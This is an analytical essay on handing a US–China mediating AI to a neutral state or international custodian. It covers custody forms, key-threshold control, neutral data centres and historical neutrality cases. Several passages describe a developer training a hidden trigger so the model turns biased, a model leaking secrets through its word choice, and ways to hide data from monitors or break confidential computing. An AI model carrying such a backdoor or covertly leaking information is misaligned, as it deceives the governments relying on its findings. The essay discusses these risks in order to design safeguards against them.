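# Placing a mediating AI in the custody of a neutral state or international organization

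## The proposal and the argument for it

A mediating AI is a system that two rival states both consult to negotiate with each other, check that each is keeping an agreement, or settle a disputed fact. The proposal is to have a third party hold and run the system so that neither rival controls it. This custodian might be a neutral state or an international organization such as the United Nations or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

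The mediator's origin is a difficulty. The United States and China perhaps have the most to gain from a mediator, but their companies also build the strongest models, so the mediator would probably come from one of them. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that at a press conference on 20 November 2026 Donald Trump portrayed the two countries as the only leading players in AI.

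Human diplomats and inspectors already do this kind of work. An AI system might do it faster, since the evidence in a dispute over computing can run to millions of lines of records. It might also protect secrets better. The records that would settle such a dispute are often the ones a state least wants its rival to see, and an inspector who has read them cannot forget them. An AI system could process them inside a sealed facility, return a short finding and retain nothing else, provided that the facility's operator deletes the rest.

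### A disputed computing run

In a hypothetical case, the United States and China have agreed that neither will train an AI model using more than a set amount of computation without telling the other. Training produces a model, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. American officials see that a data centre in China has drawn nearly its maximum power for six weeks, but Beijing has sent no notice. Beijing replies that the site was answering customers' queries with an existing model, which the agreement allows.

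The chips' activity logs would probably show who is right. In a large training run, the chips work in step and exchange data constantly, while serving customers involves many small jobs that rise and fall with demand. But the logs would also reveal much about China's computing industry, and Beijing will not show them to American inspectors. So the two governments agree to submit the logs to a model built by an American company and ask it only whether this run broke the agreement. It can answer "breach", "no breach" or "not enough evidence".

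Washington would give some weight to a finding of "no breach" because the model is American, but Beijing would give very little to a finding of "breach". The mediator would be useful only when it found against the interest of the country that built it, and Beijing, expecting this, might never hand over the logs.

A Chinese model would raise the same problem in reverse. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese AI models and their use in cyberattacks. It is hard to imagine his government accepting one of them as a judge.

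### Why it matters who built the model

Beijing would have reason to distrust the American model even without proof of bias, because the American government has at least three ways to skew the result, all of them through the developer (the company that trained the system) and the developer's home state.

Most obviously, Washington could use the law to make the developer hand over records of what Chinese officials submitted, change how the model handles such cases, or cut off the service in the middle of a dispute. It could also forbid the company to talk about any of this. The American government has recently drawn closer to its AI companies. *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), an analysis from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, describes a government review of models before their release that is only nominally voluntary. Such a review may have nothing to do with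 mediation, but officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder what else the reviewers had asked for.

The developer influences a model through training, long before any dispute. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that it learns in training, and the developer decides which texts it learns from, which answers to reward and who grades them. A developer could deliberately bias the model, for instance by training in a hidden trigger, so that it behaves impartially until a particular pattern appears in the logs. The bias could also be unintended. A model that learned about data centres mainly from American documents might treat an unfamiliar Chinese log format as a sign of concealment. In neither case would the weights contain a line of code that an inspector could point to.

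Developers often replace their models, and most users reach a model over the internet, on servers that the developer or its partners run. The two governments might therefore test one version in March and use a different one to read the logs in September. A developer that learned of the dispute could also alter the model the night before it was used, or gain leverage by withholding an update that fixes a known flaw.

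### Custody and provenance

Custody here means control over where a system runs, who may use, change or stop it, and who sees its records. Provenance means who built and trained the system, with what data and with what aims. Moving the American model to a facility in a third state changes its custody but not its provenance.

Placing a mediating AI in the custody of a neutral state or international organization would keep either party to a dispute from tampering with it. Custody would not remove a bias the developer had built in, just as moving scales to a town hall does not correct them if they were made to read light. A town clerk can check scales against a known weight. Whether a comparable test exists for an AI model is a much harder question, and the case for custody depends heavily on the answer.

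Running the model on the custodian's machines addresses two of the three worries. An American court order to the developer no longer reaches the Chinese logs, and the developer can no longer change the model unnoticed. But anything the developer put into the weights during training, on its own initiative or on government orders, remains there. States have already had disputes over tools of this sort, as Iran did with the IAEA over the agency's analytical software.

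Weights also differ from the things states have traditionally given third parties to keep, such as gold or documents, because they are a file that can be copied. The custodian would hold one copy, and the developer would presumably keep another. If the American government could get the developer's copy, it could privately test its submissions on it until it found the wording most likely to produce "breach". Beijing could not do this unless it also received the weights, which an American company would be unlikely to agree to.

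### The argument in five premises

The case for neutral custody runs as follows.

1. The parties distrust the mediating AI because the developer's home state has control over it.
2. Placing the system in a third party's custody removes that control.
3. Both parties see the custodian as neutral, and it can stay neutral when one of them puts pressure on it.
4. The custodian can inspect the system and run it without the developer.
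5. Both parties accept the people who staff the custodian's facility.

If all five hold, Washington and Beijing can both rely on a finding about the disputed run that neither would accept from the same model running on the developer's servers.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. For illustration, if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 33 per cent. They are not independent, and some of the connections between them weaken the argument further. If the custodian cannot run the system alone (4), it must call in the developer's engineers, which gives the developer back much of the control that custody was supposed to remove (2). If it refuses all updates to keep the developer out, it is left with an ageing model whose faults become better known over time.

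The first premise may be the most doubtful, though it looks the safest. "Control" can mean what the home state could do to the model in the future or what it might already have done. Custody deals only with the future. If Beijing fears what has already been done, even perfect custody would leave its distrust unchanged, and the argument would depend almost entirely on inspection. The custodian would have to be able to examine the model and show, to a suspicious government's satisfaction, that nothing is hidden in it.

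Another drawback of neutral custody is that it makes blame harder to assign. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, sorts those harms by whose actions led to them, whether the actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One category is diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody in particular answers for the damage. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. The paper does not apply the idea to treaties, but a similar problem could arise there. If the mediating AI wrongly found a breach, the developer could blame the way the custodian ran it, and the custodian could blame the training.

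The proposal is still defensible, because the alternatives are not obviously better. If each government ran its own model on the evidence, they would have two findings and the dispute would remain. The two states could build a mediator together, which would directly address concerns about the model's origin, but rival laboratories would have to cooperate on the technology over which they compete most fiercely. Custody is much less demanding, because one company hands over a finished product. The parties only need more confidence in the result than they would have in a model running under the other side's law.

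### Where things stood at the end of 2026

As of late November 2026, the mediating AI appears to exist only as a proposal. Published designs go as far as a "neutral data centre", a facility under third-party control whose hardware, software and traffic both parties can inspect. Governments took more modest steps that autumn.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a regular exchange about AI during Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, Berkowitz (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange would take place "by" November. Beijing calls it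 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "in" November. According to both texts, its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and there will also be a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, that channel is just an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body behind it. An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), raises a more important problem for mediation. It argues that the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas no shared definition of an AI incident exists. The parties would have to agree on far more than that definition before a mediating AI could judge the disputed computing run,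 no matter who had custody of it. They would need written rules that set a limit in agreed units, define training, and require notice.

It is unclear what the November exchange produced. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the APEC summit, would advance the Dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. China's summary of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

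The most specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general remark from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control. The understanding is therefore oral, its details come only from the American side, and nobody has the job of checking it. Press reports up to 24 November mention no separate session of the Dialogue, so the leaders' hour in Shenzhen may have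 been the only one. The leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Other governments want something broader. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, with the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Commentators, including The Tribune's, have likened this to the IAEA. The statement doesn't mention the IAEA, and it proposes a body to oversee other parties' systems without suggesting that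 the body should hold one of its own. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative, but that it is not binding and the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it. VOA quotes Trump as since declaring his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is a bad sign for the prospects of a UN custodian.

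A custodian in Singapore would need permission from one of the two parties to get new American chips for its mediating AI. Singapore is one of several signatories that could volunteer to be the sole custodian, an arrangement that might otherwise be simpler. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* lists the places to which shipments of such chips now need an American licence: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States, though Global Times reported that Trump said the following day that he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas.

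## What a custodian would hold and control

Before Washington and Beijing could hand the American model to a third party, they would have to agree on which parts to hand over. Different people can hold different parts of a running AI system, and a custodian might hold most of them and still have little influence over the system's answers.

### The objects of custody

The weights are the most valuable part, since anyone who can read them can copy, run or retrain them. Whoever possesses the hardware, meaning the chips, cables and building, can cut the power or open a machine, but a stolen disk of encrypted weights is worth little without the key.

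Holders of the cryptographic keys can unlock the weights, open a party's submissions and approve new software. Keys are the obvious thing to share, because dividing a key among several holders is much easier than dividing control of a building.

Standing instructions are the text that the model receives before every session, covering matters such as its role, the terms of the agreement and the answers it may give. They can matter as much as the weights. In the dispute over the Chinese data centre, a model told to report a breach only if the logs rule out every other explanation would clear almost any site, while the same model told to report any activity consistent with training would accuse many compliant sites.

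Updates replace the weights or the software around them. The supplier decides what an update contains, and whoever installs it decides when to do so, which matters if a dispute is under way. Session records contain each party's submissions and questions and the model's replies. A party needs these records to appeal against a finding, and the other side's intelligence service would also want them.

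The power to shut the system down is easy to overlook because several parties have it. The developer can refuse to renew a licence, the host state can cut the electricity, and the custodian can tell its staff to turn the system off. A government that expects to lose may care more about this power than about anything else on the list.

### Four forms of custody

Custody could take at least four forms, which differ in how many of these objects leave the developer's hands.

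| Object | Location only | Operation by the custodian | Shared keys | Full transfer of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Custodian runs a sealed copy | Sealed copy opens with enough keys | Custodian has a readable copy |
| Hardware | On the custodian's premises, run by the developer | Custodian | Custodian, with inspection by both parties | Custodian |
| Keys | Developer | Custodian, except the key to the sealed weights | Parties and custodian | Custodian |
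| Standing instructions | Developer | Custodian | Key holders approve changes | Custodian |
| Updates | Developer | Developer supplies, custodian installs | Developer supplies, key holders approve | Custodian can make its own |
| Session records | Developer | Custodian | Open with enough keys | Custodian |
| Off switch | Developer, or custodian by cutting the power | Custodian | Depends on the rule | Custodian |

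If the custodian provides only the location, the machines are in a third state but the developer still runs them over a network. That changes very little, because an American court order to the developer would still reach the Chinese logs.

When the custodian operates the system, its staff run the model and keep the records, and the developer can send updates but not install them. The developer would probably want to hide the weights even from the custodian. Recent AI chips support confidential computing, which hides code and data from the machine's operator and produces a signed statement of which code ran. The custodian could then run a model that it could not read. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes much use of this feature. But it also points out that Nvidia did not intend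 the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The custodian would have the physical access needed to attempt them.

With shared keys, the custodian still operates the system but shares the power to approve important actions with Washington and Beijing. This gives both governments some direct control over the system, so they rely less on the custodian's honesty.

A full transfer would let the custodian examine the weights for hidden behaviours, retrain the model and keep running it if the developer withdrew. The custodian would also have to protect the weights from several intelligence services that would like to steal them. Harack and colleagues, drawing on a RAND study, report that few if any institutions can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states, so the custodian could not count on exclusive possession of the weights.

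Having the custodian operate the model, with shared keys, looks the most plausible. Changing only the model's location would leave the developer's home state with nearly all the control that worried Beijing, and few companies would hand over their best model in readable form. The drawback is that the custodian cannot look inside the model it runs.

### Identical copies without a custodian

The parties could also do without a custodian by each running a copy of the same model on their own machines and comparing the answers. To check that they had the same file, they would compare its hash, a short string calculated from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Both would then enter the same evidence and standing instructions. If one copy gave "breach" and the other "no breach", somebody would probably have altered something.

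*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a close parallel. It proposes fitting AI chips with a small security processor that enforces agreed rules. If two blocs of states distrust each other, each would make its own version of the processor, and the device would lock unless the two outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without the same backdoor in the other. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so the paper suggests nesting several enclosures from different makers.

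For AI models, the comparison is also noisy, because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. A one-word finding would probably still match, but a page of advice might diverge after the first few words, and neither government could easily tell whether tampering or a difference between machines was the cause.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Both copies need the same evidence, so Washington would have to receive the logs that Beijing refuses to show it. An American developer would also have to give Beijing the model's weights. Any bias from training would be in both copies, so both would give the same wrong answer.

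Identical copies therefore suit evidence that both sides already have, such as satellite images or the text of a treaty. For secret evidence, a custodian can provide a place where the model reads logs that Washington never sees, and can limit how many times anyone may try a submission. A custodian can also break ties by holding a third copy. For devices that record a data centre's traffic, Harack and colleagues consider using three independent systems, one from each party and one from a credible third party, with an automatic alert if their records differ. If there are only two copies, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. A third copy lets the parties identify the odd one out, unless two of the holders are colluding. Running a third copy on open evidence is a much smaller job than running the only copy on secret evidence, so a cautious custodian might start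 with the third copy.

### The neutral data centre, step by step

Harack and colleagues designed their neutral data centre for secret evidence. A third state or an international institution would be in charge of it, and it would preferably be in a state not strongly aligned with either party. They take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. Both parties would also control the site directly, so the custodian would be one of three guards, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both parties agreed.

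For the disputed computing run, inspectors from both governments would first visit the data centre in China and the neutral site to compare the buildings, machines and wiring with the declared plans. Cameras, acoustic sensors and accelerometers would then monitor for tampering without revealing what the chips were computing. The inspectors would return at random, when somebody replaced a part, or when one side demanded it.

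The chips are the weak point of this step. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Taking apart and imaging a sample proves little about the rest, since there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. They suggest relying where possible on separate, simpler devices that both sides can examine, such as hardware that records network traffic. But a large mediating AI would still have to run on chips that neither government could fully inspect.

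The second step is to put a digital perimeter around each site, so that data cannot cross it without the other party noticing. The strictest version is an air gap, with no outside connection and couriers bringing in encrypted files and their keys separately. The parties could instead record all traffic, or require every incoming and outgoing file to carry encryption from both governments. A neutral body could hold a further set of keys. Harack and colleagues warn that even if the perimeter works, a state could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise, and that if the monitoring equipment is itself behind an air gap, it is unclear how anyone outside could check it.

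While the Chinese data centre works, its equipment calculates a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from each batch of data and sends the string to both governments. The string reveals nothing about the data. When Beijing later brings the full logs to the neutral facility, a computer there recalculates the strings, and they will not match if Beijing has changed even one entry. The equipment would have to be in place before the six weeks of computing began. If Beijing had simply kept its own logs, the mediator would have to rely on whatever Beijing chose to submit, however secure the mediator's custody.

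Both governments review the code that will process the logs, but Washington can keep its tests secret from Beijing, and Beijing keeps its logs secret from Washington. The facility runs the tests, gives both sides the result and deletes the sensitive data in a way that both can confirm. If the results of the automatic tests are unclear, human assessors could look at selected material under strict conditions.

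In one variant, keys from both governments lock whatever leaves the Chinese data centre until the checks are over. If the six weeks had produced a new model, Beijing could not use it until Washington released its key. This would give Beijing a strong reason to clear up any doubts, though it would also let Washington keep a very expensive model locked.

Finally, Harack and colleagues expect that each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every storage device in the facility without asking the other, because both might fear a physical attack that would expose their secrets. For a compliance check this is a sensible precaution, because the original data still exists elsewhere and the parties can repeat the check.

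Harack and colleagues think that construction could plausibly start immediately, but they doubt whether such a facility can be made secure. They write that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rivals inspect the site makes these problems harder to solve. Much of their approach depends on a neutral data centre being feasible, and they see a real possibility that it will prove infeasible. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

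Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a version that may not need a custodian. In their "trusted clusters", the state doing the checking supplies, secures and operates the machines. The state under scrutiny controls the room around them, including all communications and everyone who leaves. In the disputed run, American staff would operate American computers inside a room whose doors and cables Beijing guarded. This divides trust well, but it suits a check in which only one side has secrets to protect. In a negotiation both sides have secrets, and Beijing would have little reason to type its own into an American computer. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the field's open challenges.

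*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a much more detailed design for recording traffic, using a gateway device on the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device removes places where secret messages could be hidden, such as the timing of data packets and the spare fields in their headers, and calculates a hash of the contents. Only the hashes go to the other government. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything sent, so the owner can confirm that only correct hashes are leaving. The design does not require any processor that both sides trust.

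Checking a small sample of a state's records is enough to detect misreporting. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a state had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges would expose it with 96 per cent confidence. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus modest materials. Their paper is a specification and leaves the physical monitoring of both sites to others. For the facility that checks the data, they point to 2026 work by Tlaie Boria, in which the state under scrutiny reruns the challenged computations on hardware that certifies what was run.

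### From checking compliance to mediating

These designs assume a narrow task, with a rule that both governments have agreed on and a result that fits in a few words. A mediating AI that judges only whether the Chinese run broke the agreement has a task close to this, but one that helps the two governments negotiate the next agreement has a very different task.

One difference is how much information the answer can carry. A choice between "breach", "no breach" and "not enough evidence" carries less than two bits. A 3,000-character page of advice, at just one bit per character, carries nearly 1,900 times as much. A model with a hidden behaviour could leak the number of chips Beijing has to Washington through its choice of words, without any reader noticing. Inputs have a similar problem. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages in users' text, because people can write whatever they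 like and rewriting it might make the service worse.

The custodian would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers, because a state could piece together sensitive information from many short answers. Harack and colleagues worry that a state checking a rival's declarations about its power grid could design its queries so that the replies revealed the locations of major sites. Similarly, if the United States could ask the mediator a hundred slightly different questions about the Chinese logs, it might work out much of what was in them.

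Advice is also much harder to check. If the facility reruns a compliance test and gets the same result, both governments know that the agreed rule produced it. Rerunning the model to reproduce its advice shows at most that the model wrote it. Whether the advice favoured one side is a matter of judgment, with no agreed rule to test it against.

A mediator's need to remember conflicts with the deletion of its records. To be useful over six months of talks, it would need to remember, for example, that Beijing might accept a lower limit on training in return for more time to give notice, and that Washington might drop a demand for inspections. A file with both sides' fallback positions would be the most sensitive one the custodian held. The parties could instead approve a joint summary after each session and have the model forget the rest, but then it could not remember what each side had told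 it in confidence, which is a large part of a human mediator's job. Separate memories, each locked with one party's key, would help, although the model would still need to open both at once to look for a compromise.

Memory also makes the right to wipe the machines more consequential. If either side wipes them during a compliance check, the parties lose a few days, but a wipe in the fifth month of a negotiation could erase everything the mediator had learned. A government that disliked the way the talks were going might be tempted to order one.

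Outside tools may be the hardest problem. Harack and colleagues say that if an AI system uses tools such as the internet, data can get both in and out, which raises "potentially unresolvable problems regarding verification". A web search about a particular chip could reveal what was in the Chinese logs, and either government could plant a page for the mediator to find. The custodian could instead give the mediator an offline library that both parties had approved, but its information would be out of date.

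The custodian would also become more powerful. Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral data centre gives its host state little or no diplomatic power, particularly if there are several of them in different countries. This is plausible for a facility that runs tests and deletes the data, but much less so for one that holds both sides' secrets and runs an AI that suggests what each should concede.

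Each of these changes makes custody harder, so a first mediating AI should probably have a fixed question, a few permitted answers, no memory and no outside tools. Nobody can be sure of building even this limited system. Scher and Thiergart write that even a mutually trusted AI system for evaluating other models would depend on favourable developments in the technology.

### How many keys

Under threshold control, an action needs the keys of a set number of holders. Suppose that Washington, Beijing and the custodian hold one key each. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the governments has captured the custodian, meaning gained decisive influence over it, perhaps in secret. In a crisis, each government has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to use its key, the custodian has a 5 per cent chance, and the three decide independently. These numbers are illustrative assumptions.

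If any two of the three keys are enough, a government that has captured the custodian controls the system, so there is a 10 per cent chance that one side secretly runs the mediator. The system stalls only if at least two holders refuse, and the chance of that is 5.6 per cent. This is the sum of 3.8 per cent for the two governments alone, 0.8 per cent for each government with the custodian, and 0.2 per cent for all three.

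If the system needs all three keys, a government that captures the custodian still can't control it, because the other government has its own key. But a single refusal stalls the system. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 61 per cent, so the system stalls about 39 per cent of the time.

The choice between requiring two keys and requiring all three depends on how much worse secret control is than a stall. A stall is visible and leaves the parties roughly where they would be without a mediator. Under secret control, one party accepts a rigged finding as fair. If both sets of chances apply to the same crisis, the two-key rule is better only if secret control is less than about 3.4 times as bad as a stall. Secret control is probably worse than that, which favours requiring all three keys.

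However, refusals are unlikely to be independent, because a government that expects to lose will probably refuse. If Beijing were certain to refuse, every session would stall under the three-key rule. Under the two-key rule, a session would stall only if Washington or the custodian also refused, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Letting the likely loser block every session defeats much of the mediator's purpose.

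Under the two-key rule, Washington and the custodian could start the mediator without Beijing, but they could not make Beijing hand over its logs as evidence. The agreement would have to set a consequence for refusal. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, and that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a breach.

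Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the same approval for every action. Aarne and Petrie's scheme for updating the rules on AI chips requires more signatures to change the rules than to extend them. All the approving states must sign a change. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, but a smaller number of signatures can extend the current one, so no state can use a refusal to sign as leverage over the others. If nobody extends it, the chips lock or return to a basic set of rules.

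A mediating AI could have a similar arrangement. Changing the weights, the standing instructions or the permitted answers would need all three keys. In a crisis, the key holders would fail to agree about 39 per cent of the time, but the approved version would stay in service. Starting a session with that version, or extending its time in service, would need only two keys and would stall about 6 per cent of the time. A government that had captured the custodian could not alter the mediator, but it could start sessions alone and might use them to rehearse its submissions. The system should therefore notify every key holder of each session and limit the number of sessions.

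It is harder to set rules for stopping the system than for starting it. If any key holder can shut it down for good, a holder who would have refused to start it can stop it later. The chance of failure in a crisis then returns to 39 per cent, however easy it is to start a session. Giving each side the right to wipe the machines has almost the same effect. Even if only the two governments have that right, the chance that at least one uses it would be 36 per cent on the same assumptions. A compromise would be to let any holder pause the system for three days and require two to prolong the pause. Each party could also wipe its own submissions at any time, but not the weights or the other side's records. Two holders, such as a government and a custodian it had captured, could still keep the system off indefinitely.

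Aarne and Petrie describe another trick that expiry dates allow, in which a state agrees to a stricter new version while secretly extending the old one for its own use. They suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers its approvals and will not issue two that conflict.

All of this depends on the machine refusing to act without enough keys, and the custodian has physical possession of the machine. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with physical access to the hardware might break confidential computing to steal data or change how the system behaves. A captured custodian, or a state that had seized the site, might therefore get around a three-key rule with only one key. Inspections and tamper sensors would have to protect the machinery that counts the keys. Losing a single key, or having it destroyed, would also make the three-key rule impossible to satisfy. Spare keys would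 solve that problem, but each one could be stolen.

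## What makes a custodian neutral

The third premise of the argument for custody is that both governments see the custodian as neutral and that it can stay neutral under pressure. No arrangement of keys helps much if one government refuses to deal with the custodian or later walks out. "Neutral" can mean at least four things here, and a state or organization may be neutral in one sense but not the others.

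### Four senses of neutrality

Legal neutrality is the position of a state that stays out of a war between other states. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not join the fighting or let either army move troops or supplies across its territory. Any limits it sets on private arms sales must apply equally to both sides. These rules offer little help with the disputed computing run, since the United States and China are not at war. If they were, the conventions would let a neutral state keep its telegraph and telephone cables open to both countries as long as it treated both alike. Nobody has settled whether that rule would also cover a data centre.

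Impartiality describes how a custodian behaves, including whether it gives Washington and Beijing the same number of sessions, the same access to records and the same notice of updates. An ally of one side could treat both sides equally in these ways, at least until doing so harmed its own interests.

Independence means that neither party can do the custodian serious harm over a decision that party dislikes. It depends on who supplies the custodian's money, security and chips. It comes in degrees, because almost every state trades with both countries.

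Acceptance is the consent of both parties to use this custodian. *What's so Bad about Bias?*, an article from the International Center for Cooperation and Conflict Resolution, points out that the UN's 2012 guidance for mediators lists consent and impartiality separately among its eight fundamentals. *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* (Stroup, 2026), a paper for the Finnish peace organization CMI, argues that legitimacy is not a fixed attribute but something mediators build in specific relationships. If so, nobody could certify a custodian as neutral in general, and Washington and Beijing could only find it acceptable for this job. Stroup also notes that Qatar, Türkiye and China are mediating more as Western states and multilateral bodies become less prominent. Qatar hosts a large American air base and Türkiye belongs to NATO, so legal neutrality can hardly explain their success.

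Custody strictly requires only that both parties accept the custodian, but either can withdraw its acceptance overnight. The other three conditions matter mainly because they give a government reasons to accept a custodian and make it more awkward to reject one later.

### The supervisory commission in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 based neutrality almost entirely on acceptance by both sides. It set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four members and defined neutral nations as those "whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". The UN Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, named Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders named Poland and Czechoslovakia, which belonged to the Soviet bloc. The definition concerned only whether a country's forces had fought, so Poland qualified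 even though nobody thought it was independent of Moscow. Each side tolerated the other's choices in return for its own.

The armistice barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, apart from one-for-one replacements. To check this, the commission stationed inspection teams at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and kept others ready to investigate reported violations. Each side's nominees supplied half of every team, so a disagreement could end in a tie that nobody could break. A separate commission dealt with prisoners of war who refused to go home. It had the same four states plus India, whose vote could break a tie.

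The Swiss and Swedish members complained that their colleagues were obstructing inspections in the North, and their governments soon pressed to shrink the commission or end it. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. The teams there withdrew in June and those in the North followed, leaving the commission with little to do beyond the demilitarized zone. A year later the UN Command said it no longer considered itself bound by the limits on new weapons.

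The North withdrew its own acceptance much later. After Czechoslovakia split, Pyongyang refused to recognize the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission and made the delegation leave in 1993. It forced out the Poles in 1995. Both countries still met the armistice's definition of neutral, because their troops had not fought in Korea. But they had left the Soviet bloc, and the North no longer had any reason to want them there.

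A mediating AI would remove one source of ties, because a single model would read the logs. People would still have to decide whether a sensor alarm amounted to tampering or whether an update was safe to install. If each government named half the custodian's board, those decisions could stall as the inspections did. A casting vote like India's could break a tie, but both sides would again have to find someone they trusted to hold it.

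### Switzerland in Tehran and Moscow

A protecting power looks after another state's interests in a country where that state has no embassy. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980, when Washington broke off relations during the hostage crisis. Swiss diplomats help American citizens there and carry messages between the two governments, as they did in January 2020 after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and war seemed close. The role requires the consent of both governments, which is probably easy to give because the Swiss do not judge who is right.

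In 2022, Russia stopped accepting Switzerland as a neutral intermediary. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. Ukraine later asked Switzerland to represent its interests in Moscow, but in August the Russian foreign ministry refused, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could not act as a go-between or a representative.

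Switzerland had a good case that it was still legally neutral. The Hague rules do not forbid economic sanctions, and the Swiss had refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. But Swiss economic policy was no longer impartial, and that seems to have mattered more to Moscow than the law did. Even so, Russia kept Switzerland as its protecting power in Georgia, a role the Swiss had held since 2009. In July 2022 Russia also signed a deal on Ukrainian grain exports that Türkiye brokered with the UN. Türkiye was a NATO member whose manufacturers had sold Ukraine armed drones, but it had not joined the sanctions.

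Russia may also have had little interest in any channel to Kyiv that it did not choose, so its stated reason may not be the whole explanation. Even so, if a custodian adopted American export controls on chips, whether from conviction or under pressure, Beijing could cite this as a reason to reject a finding it expected to be unfavorable.

### The case for a biased mediator

Some scholars doubt that a mediator needs to be neutral. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, gives the best-known formal argument and opens with two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn the Argentine leader that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but the Argentines did not believe it because Haig sympathized with the British. In 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor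 Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic that a ground attack was a serious prospect. Milosevic gave way. Kydd argues that the warning was credible because Russia was on Serbia's side and would not have urged a concession unless Serbia needed to make it. He acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia had already drifted from Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

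The model behind this has five premises.

1. One side, the holder, has something that the other, the challenger, wants. The holder does not know whether the challenger would fight for it.
2. The mediator has some private but imperfect information about this.
3. The mediator's words cost nothing, and the holder cannot check them.
4. The mediator loses something if there is a war, and may also care how the two sides divide what is in dispute.
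5. The mediator says whatever serves its own interests.

A mediator who only wants peace will always tell the holder that the challenger means to fight, because a frightened holder concedes more, which makes war less likely. The holder knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who also wants the holder to do well would admit it if the challenger were bluffing, so the holder can believe that mediator's warnings.

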